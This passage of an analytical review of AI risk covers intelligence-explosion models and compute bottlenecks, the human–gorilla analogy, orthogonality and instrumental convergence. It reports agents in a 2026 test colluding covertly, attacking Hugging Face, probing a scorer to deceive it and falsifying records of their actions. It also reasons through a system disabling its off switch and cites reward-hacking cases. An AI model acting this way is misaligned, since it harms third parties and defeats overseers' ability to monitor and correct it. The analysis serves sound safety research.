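The exponent β already allows for diminishing returns, but it treats them as constant. Real research may use up its easy gains and then slow abruptly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking the apples within its reach. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways progress could stall. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. And if two processes each account for half of a system's cost, making one free only halves the total. Either limit could soon end a spurt of growth. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

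Researchers have argued most about compute. AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, so millions of artificial researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful planning can replace many experiments, but if it is well below 1, extra thinking is worth little without extra experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which admits that there is no good estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other in AI research but notes that such dependence is common in the rest of the economy.

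Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, a measure of how easily thinking and compute can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at close to full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ is about zero, and extra thinkers add nothing without extra experiments. In their model, an explosion is plausible with the higher value and very unlikely with the lower one.

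Both results come from the same 27 observations. The data on research compute are especially weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The assumption comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not distort σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

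The practical question is how small an experiment can be and still show what will work at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Other discoveries, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are useful only in large ones. With a fixed stock of chips, AI systems doing research might make many more discoveries of this kind than they could use.

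Data could hold back some fields much more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have responded by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and it suits much of AI research too. It works less well in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, than across all abilities. AI could become very good at improving its own efficiency while its usefulness grew slowly in fields where answers are harder to check.

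Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip.

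An intelligence explosion needs both the capability and the efficiency of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, however much compute it had. AI that could do 90% of them would raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

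Tadepalli estimates the returns to research separately for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so both are above 1, but both intervals include values below it. When he draws values at random from the ranges of uncertainty, an explosion follows in 49% of cases. It never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is too high if such shortages are serious.

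Slow experiments can also limit how fast machine intelligence grows. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing what to test, but each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always made the best choice finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The advantage of intelligence is also limited, because an agent that always makes the best choice can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses.

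Much of this follows from the setup of Luuk's simulation, in which a clever agent cannot design one test that settles several questions or replace a test with a calculation. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and most experiments in AI research are digital. His argument is therefore a better guide to how quickly a superintelligence could develop new drugs or materials than to how quickly AI could reach superintelligence.

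### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. The hypothesis, which he finds in Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, is that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for instance, relies on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, but Thorstad sees little reason to accept this premise.

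One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 keeping this up took some 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. These figures show diminishing returns, but the returns are still high enough to allow an explosion. The number of researchers doubled slightly more than four times over those 43 years, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output. In the model above, r would be about 5. The true figure for labour alone is lower, because chipmakers also spent far more on equipment.

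Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. Ord partly answers this by pointing out that Elo, the usual chess rating, is a logarithmic scale. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo points, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the shape of a performance curve is weak evidence for or against an explosion.

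Thorstad's appeals to bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. Researchers who model explosions accept that such limits exist, but disagree with him about how much progress would come before reaching them. He may well be right that the evidence does not support a rise of many orders of magnitude. But a much smaller rise would still cause trouble for institutions, which could not keep up with a few years of ordinary progress in a few months. His arguments do far less to rule that out.

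### The feedback in 2026

The leading AI companies already use AI throughout their research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then pasted in short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from the same document showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released the year before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Google says it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

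All these figures come from companies that sell AI, and most measure activity rather than research progress. Eight times as many lines of code could mean much faster research, or just longer programs. There is also some outside evidence. One automated system proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2024 this length has doubled about every three months. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that would take a skilled person several months, and many AI research projects are no longer than that.

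Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time the efficiency of algorithms grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. On these figures, an acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%.

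The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling would be only about 4% per point.

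The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, a more recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the staff's own estimate would exceed. The average also obscures an upward trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the next few points may matter more than the last sixteen. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that the newest systems are probably approaching it. This seems a fair reading, but we cannot use the calculation to predict when AI will cross the threshold, because changing one input can change the result.

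Forecasts vary accordingly. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with a strong forecasting record how likely it was that the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. This could happen without growth tripling if the successors take months to train or bring smaller and smaller gains. The METR note by two economists does not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and it concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

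## The comparison with gorillas and other species

Even if AI improves slowly, people may eventually share the world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. No such machines exist to study, so several writers have turned to the nearest precedent, which is what happened to other animals once humans became the most intelligent species on Earth.

### Three versions of the argument

Bostrom's comparison between humans and gorillas starts from a claim about why humans dominate. Other animals have "stronger muscles or sharper claws", Bostrom writes, but people have cleverer brains. Spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

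1. Humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
2. Machines could come to exceed humans in the same respect.
3. When one group greatly exceeds another in this respect, the fate of the weaker group depends mainly on what the stronger group does.
4. Therefore the fate of humanity would come to depend mainly on what the machines do.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell poses the "gorilla problem" of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. The Cato Institute's review of the book quotes his view that gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond the one humans allow them. In his later essay, Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Humans have this kind of power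 over gorillas, which cannot stop a government from clearing their forest and have no say in how long it stays protected. A gorilla in a well-guarded park may live well and still have no autonomy in Russell's sense.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument. *AGI safety from first principles* breaks it into four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans; these systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; those goals will by default conflict with what people want; and such systems would then gain control of humanity's future. Bostrom's argument and Russell's question concern who holds power. Ngo's conclusion also concerns what the machines would do with it, so he needs two claims about goals that the other versions don't.

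The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes the argument as saying that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an aid to intuition. How far to trust the intuition depends on how human dominance has affected other animals and on whether machines would resemble a new species in the relevant ways.

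### How other animals have fared

Mountain gorillas live in two small populations, one in the Virunga Mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and one around Bwindi in Uganda. The Virunga population fell to its lowest point, 242, in 1981, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). By 2010 it had recovered to an estimated 480, and the next census counted 604. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports at least 459 in the Bwindi area in 2018, up from 400 in 2011. The two counts give the usual world total of 1,063, or about one mountain gorilla for every seven and a half million people. Guschanski, in *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, warns that the figures may not be accurate. Results from a newer census have not yet been published, but Joward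 Baluku, an official at Uganda's wildlife ministry, says preliminary data show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

The gorillas recovered because people changed their behaviour. Baluku credits conservation measures, including a scheme that gives nearby communities a share of gorilla tourism revenue and so a reason to want the animals alive. The main dangers he names also come largely from people: human diseases, unrest in eastern Congo and climate change. Both the threats and the recovery fit the claim that the gorillas' fate depends on humans, and the recovery shows that such dependence can go well for the weaker side, at least for a while.

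Other apes have had less attention. Tageblatt's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026) describes a study that found signs of hope for mountain gorillas, but not for eastern lowland gorillas, which are also among the most threatened apes. The Independent's *426 chimpanzees share habitat with mountain gorillas* reports that researchers only recently made the first dedicated count of chimpanzees in Bwindi and found 426. Until then, conservationists had estimated the number from gorilla surveys. The institute that ran the count warns of habitat loss as large-scale farming replaces varied forest, although the farmers presumably don't intend to harm chimpanzees.

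Mammal biomass, the total weight of all living mammals, gives a broader picture. In Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of it, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, including whales. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land. The same article gives the figures behind this table, in millions of tonnes:

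| Date | Wild land mammals | Humans and their animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none | 120 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | almost none | 90 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Today | about 20 | about 1,050 | about 1,070 |

The older figures are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for ignoring this uncertainty, and argues that past numbers of grazing animals were probably higher, which would make the decline even steeper. Today's figure for wild mammals is also partly modelled, because researchers have global population reports for only about 6% of land species. But those species account for most of the weight, and the wild share stays well below 10% on any reasonable assumption. The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers made the estimates for the period since 1850,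 reports that the combined weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen by about 70% since then.

More than 178 of the world's large mammal species died out in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, which accompanied the spread of humans across the continents (Ritchie, 2021). The climate was also changing during much of this period, and scientists still disagree about how much it contributed. The human role is clearer on islands that people reached later. Moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, had survived every earlier change of climate but died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement. The settlers wanted food, and it is unlikely that any of them meant to wipe out a species.

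Most known vertebrate species have nevertheless survived human dominance so far. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, or survive only in captivity, over the last 520 years. This is about 1% of known vertebrate species. The true number is higher because some species vanished before anyone described them. Many surviving species are also much rarer than they were.

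Rats thrive in cities that spend heavily on killing them, and humans have never eliminated mosquitoes. These cases limit the third premise, because they show that a more intelligent species does not control everything that lives beside it. But rats and mosquitoes survive because they are small, numerous and quick to breed. Humans, like gorillas and moas, are large and breed slowly, so the rats' success gives little reason to expect that humans would do as well beside a more intelligent species.

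### What domestication shows

The animals whose numbers have grown most under human rule are the ones humans use. Cattle alone make up 38% of mammal biomass, more than people do. But people decide which cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. Similarly, even if machines kept humans around because humans were useful, humans might have little control over their own lives.

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". When cars and tractors took over horses' work in the twentieth century, people in industrial countries bred far fewer horses, without any hostility toward them. Mountain gorillas may be similarly vulnerable where their protection depends on tourist revenue, although many people value gorillas for their own sake and would pay to protect them without ever visiting.

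Domestication also offers a model in which humans are still the breeders. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, points out that biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems met this test when the paper was written, because developers chose which systems to build, copy, release or withdraw. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, so competition under human control need not produce anything like a wild predator. This reassurance would no longer apply if AI systems "went feral" by beginning to copy themselves without supervision.

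Dog breeding has two weaknesses as a model for AI development. First, breeders choose which traits to select for, and some have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich accept this and say that a domesticated AI system, such as a weapon, need not be safe. Second, the model fits present AI systems better than future ones, because breeders have always been far more intelligent than their animals and could recognize and remove aggressive dogs. Domesticating a superintelligence would mean domesticating something that understood the breeder's plans better than the breeder did, which nobody has done.

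### Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

The first premise of the gorilla argument is that humans are dominant because of their intelligence. Human population growth gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Circling the drain* uses an estimate of some 4 million people about 11,000 years ago, and by 2015 there were 7.3 billion. Human brains hardly changed in that time, but people gained farms, then cities, engines and fertiliser. Our World in Data attributes most of the growth in mammal biomass to such outside sources of energy and food, which no wild animal could use.

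In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mainly to accumulated culture, which grows as people learn from one another and each generation adds to what it inherited. Without that knowledge, even clever people can be helpless. In the 1840s the crews of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in a region where Inuit families had long known how to find food and make warm clothing. The Inuit were no more intelligent than the sailors, but they had learned techniques that took many generations to develop. Henrich also argues that culture and brains drove each other's growth, because a larger stock of know-how favoured individuals with bigger brains and better social learning, who then added to it.

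This changes the first premise but doesn't refute it. Gorillas do not build up technology over centuries, and differences in the brain are at least part of the reason. Bostrom already allowed for culture in 2009, when he described brains as responsible for complex social organisation and the accumulation of scientific and technical advances. Boudry and Friederich, who cite Henrich, likewise say that humans came to dominate through collective intelligence in particular. The premise is most plausible when "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from others and work together in large numbers.

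On this reading, a single machine slightly more intelligent than any person would not dominate humanity, much as a lone human without equipment does not dominate a forest full of gorillas. The machine would face billions of people with their institutions, tools and records. To dominate humans as humans dominate gorillas, machines would have to outperform human civilisation as a whole, not just its most gifted members.

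But machines could acquire a similar body of culture much faster than humans built theirs, because developers can train a model on much of what humanity has written and then copy it. If one copy makes a discovery, the others can have it almost at once. Henrich's account therefore makes dominance by one clever machine less plausible but strengthens the case that a large, well-coordinated population of machines could become dominant.

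Ngo writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. An equally intelligent species that cared only about solving puzzles might have left the gorillas' forests alone. Evolution gave humans this drive. Machines would not necessarily have it, but developers might create something similar by training systems to pursue ambitious goals.

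### Intelligence without a single scale

The second premise is that machines could exceed humans in the same respect that humans exceed gorillas. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, denies that there is any such respect. In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A person may be good with shapes and bad with people, and machines differ from one another even more.

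In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies to Kelly that a machine could exceed humans in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. But he does not think the argument about risk depends on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans let them.

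Russell's reply is effective against the claim that all concern about superintelligence is confused. Humans can control chimpanzees' future by being better at the things that give control, such as planning, inventing tools and acting together, even if they aren't better at everything. The reply is a weaker defence of simple comparisons between species, and Russell himself later rejected the idea of measuring AI on a single scale. He observes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence.

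If he is right, dependence might also arrive unevenly. A government could come to rely on machines for cyber defence, a field few of its officials understood, while people still ran its courts and hospitals. Gorillas faced a species that was ahead of them in nearly everything relevant to control, whereas humans may face systems that are far ahead in some fields and behind in others. That would give people bargaining power for as long as the machines relied on human abilities, but it would also make it harder to tell when people had become dependent.

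### How machines differ from a new species

Gorillas did not design humans or influence what they would want, and they had no way of knowing that anything important was happening. People, by contrast, choose how to build and train AI systems, can test them before release, and can argue about whether to build them at all. Bostrom included this advantage in the comparison from the start. It is probably the most important difference, because human choices could shape AI before it becomes the more powerful party.

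The advantage of making the first move depends on how well people use it. Developers cannot fully predict the results of their training methods, and several competing groups with different aims are making that move at the same time. The advantage may also shrink before superintelligence arrives. People still decide which AI systems to release, a choice apes never had about humans, but AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic and so help make their successors.

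The forum essay *Are We Their Chimps?* argues that a sufficiently capable system trained on a large body of human knowledge would identify with humans, share a collective memory with them, and recognise them as its precursors, much as humans feel some kinship with chimpanzees. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who likens the relationship to that of a mother and child.

The essay's own example counts against it, because humans feel some kinship with chimpanzees and the chimpanzees' forests are still shrinking. People can also know a great deal about a species without caring about it, as biologists can with malarial mosquitoes. Training on human writing might well give machines many human values, but the human record includes the treatment of cattle and moas as well as the protection of gorillas. Hinton's comparison is more useful because mothers are far more capable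 than their babies and reliably look after them. Mothers do so partly because evolution shaped them to, and developers would have to find their own way to produce something as dependable.

A further difference is that humans already live with agents more capable than any individual. Russell counts corporations and nations as agents, since they perceive and act. No one could design an airliner alone, but an aircraft manufacturer can. A citizen who knows nothing about engineering can still sue the manufacturer or vote for a government that regulates it. If ordinary people can govern bodies that outperform them, the third premise cannot be true of every difference in ability.

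This is a real counterexample, but organisations have weaknesses that superintelligent machines might lack. They consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Organisations also work slowly enough for courts and parliaments to respond, though often late. And citizens restrain a large company through other large organisations, such as courts, regulators and rival firms, whose abilities are roughly comparable to its own. The precedent suggests that humans might keep some control over superintelligent machines if other capable systems, loyal to humans, could check them, but it gives much less reason to think that unaided people could do so.

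### From dependence to harm

The comparison gives good reason to think that if machines surpassed human civilisation in planning, invention and coordination, and humans had no lasting way to control them, humanity's future would depend mainly on what the machines did. This would be true even if they treated people well, so someone who values autonomy for its own sake would have reason to object to such a future even if it were comfortable.

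How humans have treated other species does not show how superintelligent machines would behave, because that treatment has varied so much. People have guarded mountain gorillas, bred cattle in enormous numbers, cleared forests where chimpanzees live and hunted moas to extinction. Humans are much more intelligent than all of these animals, so the size of the gap in intelligence explains very little of the variation. The animals' fates differed mostly because of what people wanted, what they noticed and what restraints they accepted.

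Hostility explains little of the harm either. Most of it was a side effect of farming, hunting and settlement, so a superintelligent machine would not have to hate people to endanger them. But it would not need farmland or meat, and whether it would compete with people for land, energy or anything else depends on its goals. The comparison with gorillas does not show what those goals would be, so Ngo's argument depends on its two claims about goals, in which he has least confidence. He is most confident that people will build systems much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that such systems would gain control if they were autonomous and their goals conflicted with people's.

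Ngo nevertheless thinks the argument deserves serious effort, and borrows an analogy from Russell to explain why. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land on Earth within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still agree that the landing would matter enormously and that they should prepare for it. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to any risk, however small. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were much less than 1%, he argues, the concepts and arguments would probably contain basic confusions, which researchers should clear up before trying to prevent the catastrophe itself.

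## Would superintelligent machines act against human interests?

The mountain gorillas' recovery shows that a species can depend on a more intelligent one and still do well. Whether people would do well alongside superintelligent machines depends on the machines' goals and the side effects of pursuing them. Most arguments that the machines would do harm rest on two theses from a 2012 paper by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so intelligence alone will not give a machine decent goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, so even a harmless-looking goal could bring it into conflict with people.

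### Can a very intelligent machine have a pointless goal?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a machine whose only goal is to compute decimals of pi. If its makers improved it until it could out-think any mathematician, it would find faster algorithms, design better chips and predict how its makers would react to its plans. It would get better at working out which actions produce more decimals, but it would have no reason to change its goal. Developers who want a machine with good goals therefore have to give it those goals. The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them.

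In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claimed only that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which the two are compatible in every environment, from a weak version, on which they are compatible in at least one. It offers counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, a more powerful machine might promise to compute a trillion decimals of pi if a machine built to compute pi adopts a different goal. Such cases do not refute the weak version, which is enough to cause concern because developers might create a dangerous combination by accident.

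*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses a more serious objection, raised by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. But the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control seems to concern general intelligence like that of humans, which includes asking whether a goal is worth having. A machine with that ability might examine a goal, such as its interest in pi, and drop it. Müller and Cannon tentatively conclude that no single sense of the word supports the whole argument. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer had a related hope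 that the capacity to reason might lead to moral insight.

Humans seem to have gained control over other species through planning, invention and coordination. These abilities are all instrumental, which counts against the objection's assumption that gaining control requires reflection on one's goals. A machine that could question its goal might also keep it, just as a person can follow an argument against eating meat and still eat it. The pi machine would even have a reason to protect its goal from revision, since a version with a different goal would compute fewer decimals. Müller and Cannon give grounds for thinking that a reflective machine might come to have good aims, but not for relying on it.

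Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, however. It gives no information about which goals real machines are likely to have.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

Suppose a system's only goal is to find a cure for cancer. If it runs for a year, it has a 60% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance its operators will switch it off on the first day. Its overall chance is then 54%, and disabling the switch would raise it to 60%. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove a theorem or build up a share portfolio, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. Extra computers and money would usually help with these goals too.

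Alexander Turner, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proved that under fairly broad conditions, gaining power and resources is the best way to achieve most objectives. He adds that plans that avoid shutdown are better for the vast majority of objectives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues, without any claim about most goals, that if a goal requires a machine to keep operating for a period, shutting it down early by definition reduces how far it achieves that goal.

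A superintelligent system could harm people without being hostile to them. Russell imagines people asking such a system to cure cancer as fast as possible, without specifying that it must not harm anyone. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because this is the quickest way to run the trials.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, if the cancer system disliked overriding its operators more than it valued six extra percentage points of success, it would leave the switch alone. A prediction of catastrophe requires showing that machines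 would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's show this. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly argues that randomly selected desires produce only biases towards particular choices, not guarantees. According to *The Veto Variable*, however, Gallow does find a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards "choices which afford more choices later on".

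Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not determine how much of it an agent will seek. But in his example, he leaves the bank alone because his other values outweigh the money. A machine would likewise be safe only if its values reliably outweighed whatever it could gain. A superintelligence might gain far more than six percentage points by escaping human control, and its risk of getting caught might be far smaller.

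### Can developers give machines the right goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that developers cannot do this with present methods. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" will cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same reasoning as the basis for the ban that MIRI wants.

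The argument that superintelligent machines would act against human interests starts with how developers make AI systems. Engineers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights or set those goals by hand. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

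Thorstad describes several small cases of this kind. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head.

Scher and colleagues argue that such errors would be more dangerous in a much more capable system, because the better a system gets at long tasks, the more effectively it pursues whatever goal it has. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of its other activities. Developers could not correct the mistake afterwards. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but this failure might leave nobody to study it. Scher and colleagues add that companies have not solved much easier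 problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models cheat and lie despite their developers' efforts.

These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not establish near-certain doom. Scher and colleagues believe that developers will probably not solve the alignment problem before someone builds the first superintelligence. They do not fully defend this view, and they offer their reasons only as intuitions for why success is "far from guaranteed", which would be true even if the chance of failure were 30%. The case for near-certainty also needs the claim that almost any goal training might produce would lead to extinction if a superintelligence pursued it. The agents with the keys and the bucket show that training can miss its target, but not that it would miss by so much that people could not survive the result. Thorstad points out that a system which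 cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. A defender of the book could reply that small errors grow when a very powerful system optimises for them. Some errors may grow in this way, but nobody knows what share.

Thorstad also thinks that dangerous errors become less likely as systems learn more. A literal-minded machine might misread an order to cure cancer quickly, but language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that a system trained in many situations is less likely to have its goal go wrong in a new one. The GPT-4o conversation is weak evidence because it tests what a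 model knows about morality, and Turner had already pointed out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

Measurements of how models behave provide better evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The company was assessing its own product, but the result suggests that developers can improve such behaviour when they work on it.

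AI might also do much of the alignment research itself. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have autonomously produced better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. Safety research might keep pace with AI development if the same software speeds up both. But one result on one problem is far from showing that this will happen, and such research is easiest to automate where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Chan and colleagues add that using AI for oversight is still unreliable, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Automated alignment research is therefore most promising while people can still check it.

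### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

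The agents mainly tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They expected it to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included such a check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of an agent's actions, though the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests.

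This counts against Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their behaviour also fits instrumental convergence well. They started with the ordinary goal of passing a test and went on to seek access, allies and ways to hide what they had done.

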